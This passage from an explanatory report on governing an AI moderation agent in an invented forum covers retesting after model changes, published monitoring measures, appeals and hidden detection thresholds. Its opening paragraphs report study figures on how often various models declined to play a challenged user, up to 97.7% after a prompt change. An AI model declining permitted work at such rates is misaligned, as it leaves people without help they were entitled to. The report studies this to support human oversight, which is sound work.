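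Given the same prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 declined in 12.6% of cases and its successor, GPT-5.5, declined in 40.5%. The gap was 50 percentage points in one Reddit community, r/Showerthoughts, but only 3 in r/buildapc, where people discuss building computers, so a forum can't rely on a test from another community. Across models from different providers, the rate ranged from 0% for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B to 51.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Changing only the community's name in the prompt moved Claude's rate from 42.7% to 97.7%.

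In the study's own audit, the version of Claude accounted for only about 2.5 points of the 25-point difference in r/buildapc. The default instructions and the software around the model accounted for the rest. The audit used only 40 responses per setting, but it weakens another headline result, which attributes the difference to a silent change of version. An update to the surrounding software is therefore also a reason for a forum to retest.

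The models in this study played a user whose post had been challenged, not a moderator. Some prompts asked what a typical user would write, so a refusal could be a prediction of what people would do. The researchers merged the escalation category with substantive replies because the labels were too inconsistent, so the study doesn't measure changes in escalation itself. Still, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that two models from one family handed over decisions at very different points, and together the results are a strong reason to retest thresholds after every model change.

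The study also supports keeping hard limits out of the prompt. When told always to decline, four of six models declined at least 99.9% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.7 declined only 93.5% of the time and Llama 94.2%. The researchers' software had misread some of Llama's refusals as replies.

The invented forum records the model version, provider, prompt and surrounding software, and requests a fixed model version where the provider offers one. If any of these changes, the stewards rerun the written cases, recalibrate the scores on the forum's own messages and repeat the shadow running before the agent acts again. If the provider retires the old version before the new one has passed, the agent stops. In the meantime, a simple word list raises crisis alerts, which produces more false alarms.

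### Measures to publish and events that move a line

The forum publishes three measures each month. The bounds are invented.

| Measure | What members see | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Missed test cases | Misses and totals, by type of case | A single missed crisis case stops a release |
| Time to a human | The median and the slowest 5%, with nights shown separately | More than one crisis alert in 20 waits over ten minutes |
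| Decisions overturned | The share reversed on appeal, and the share reversed in a random sample | Stewards reverse 12 or more in a sample of 100 |

The overturn rate should be reported as a share of both appealed decisions and all decisions. If members appeal six of the agent's 120 daily decisions and win three, stewards have overturned 50% of the appealed decisions but only 2.5% of the total. A low figure may mean that the agent is accurate, that stewards approve everything, or that members have stopped appealing. To test the stewards, the forum sometimes plants a wrong decision in the sample and sees whether a steward reverses it.

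The forum does not publish monthly counts of coercion cases because the community is small. If a report listed one case, Neil might guess whose it was.

Several events prompt a review of the thresholds even when the measures look normal. If two stewards leave, each case takes up a larger share of the remaining stewards' time, so the ordinary thresholds may have to change. A sudden influx of members changes the base rate, and a new community rule changes what counts as a real case.

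Every real missed crisis prompts an investigation and, if the post's author agrees, becomes a test case. It doesn't automatically lower the escalation threshold. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would add about 20 false alerts a day, and stewards should know how many more crises they would catch.

Any steward may restrict the agent immediately, but giving it more freedom requires notice and a vote. Amira's proposal to raise the crisis threshold must follow the slower procedure because the agent would escalate fewer messages to people. She first has to show how many real crisis signals in the test set fall between the old threshold and the new one.

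### Appeals and exact limits

York and McSherry recommend that people be able to add context when they appeal, and that human moderators decide appeals promptly. On the invented forum, every visible intervention includes an appeal link. The friend whom the agent told off for a joke could use it to explain the joke.

Appeals reveal the agent's wrongful interventions more often than its failures to act. People appeal when the agent wrongly hides a message, but a member whose cry for help went unnoticed is unlikely to complain. If the stewards adjusted the thresholds only in response to appeals, the agent would gradually intervene less and miss more cases that need attention. Members can therefore also complain that nobody acted. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act similarly covers complaints from people whose reports a platform has rejected.

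To appeal, members need to know what the agent may do. The forum publishes the bands and the hard limits, but withholds the exact score thresholds and the signs that trigger alerts about coercion or grooming, because Neil or Dan could use them to avoid detection. A steward from a partner forum checks that the unpublished settings match what the stewards approved. Secrecy offers limited protection, because a member can post variations of an insult and see which ones the agent hides.

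Some members will stay just below any published limit. Suppose the forum announces that the agent slows a thread after five personal attacks in an hour, and Ruth stops at four. A steward can still act after her first attack, since the limit binds only the agent. If many quarrels now stop at exactly four attacks and the targets still leave the forum, the limit is too high, or it should count attacks on one person across several threads.
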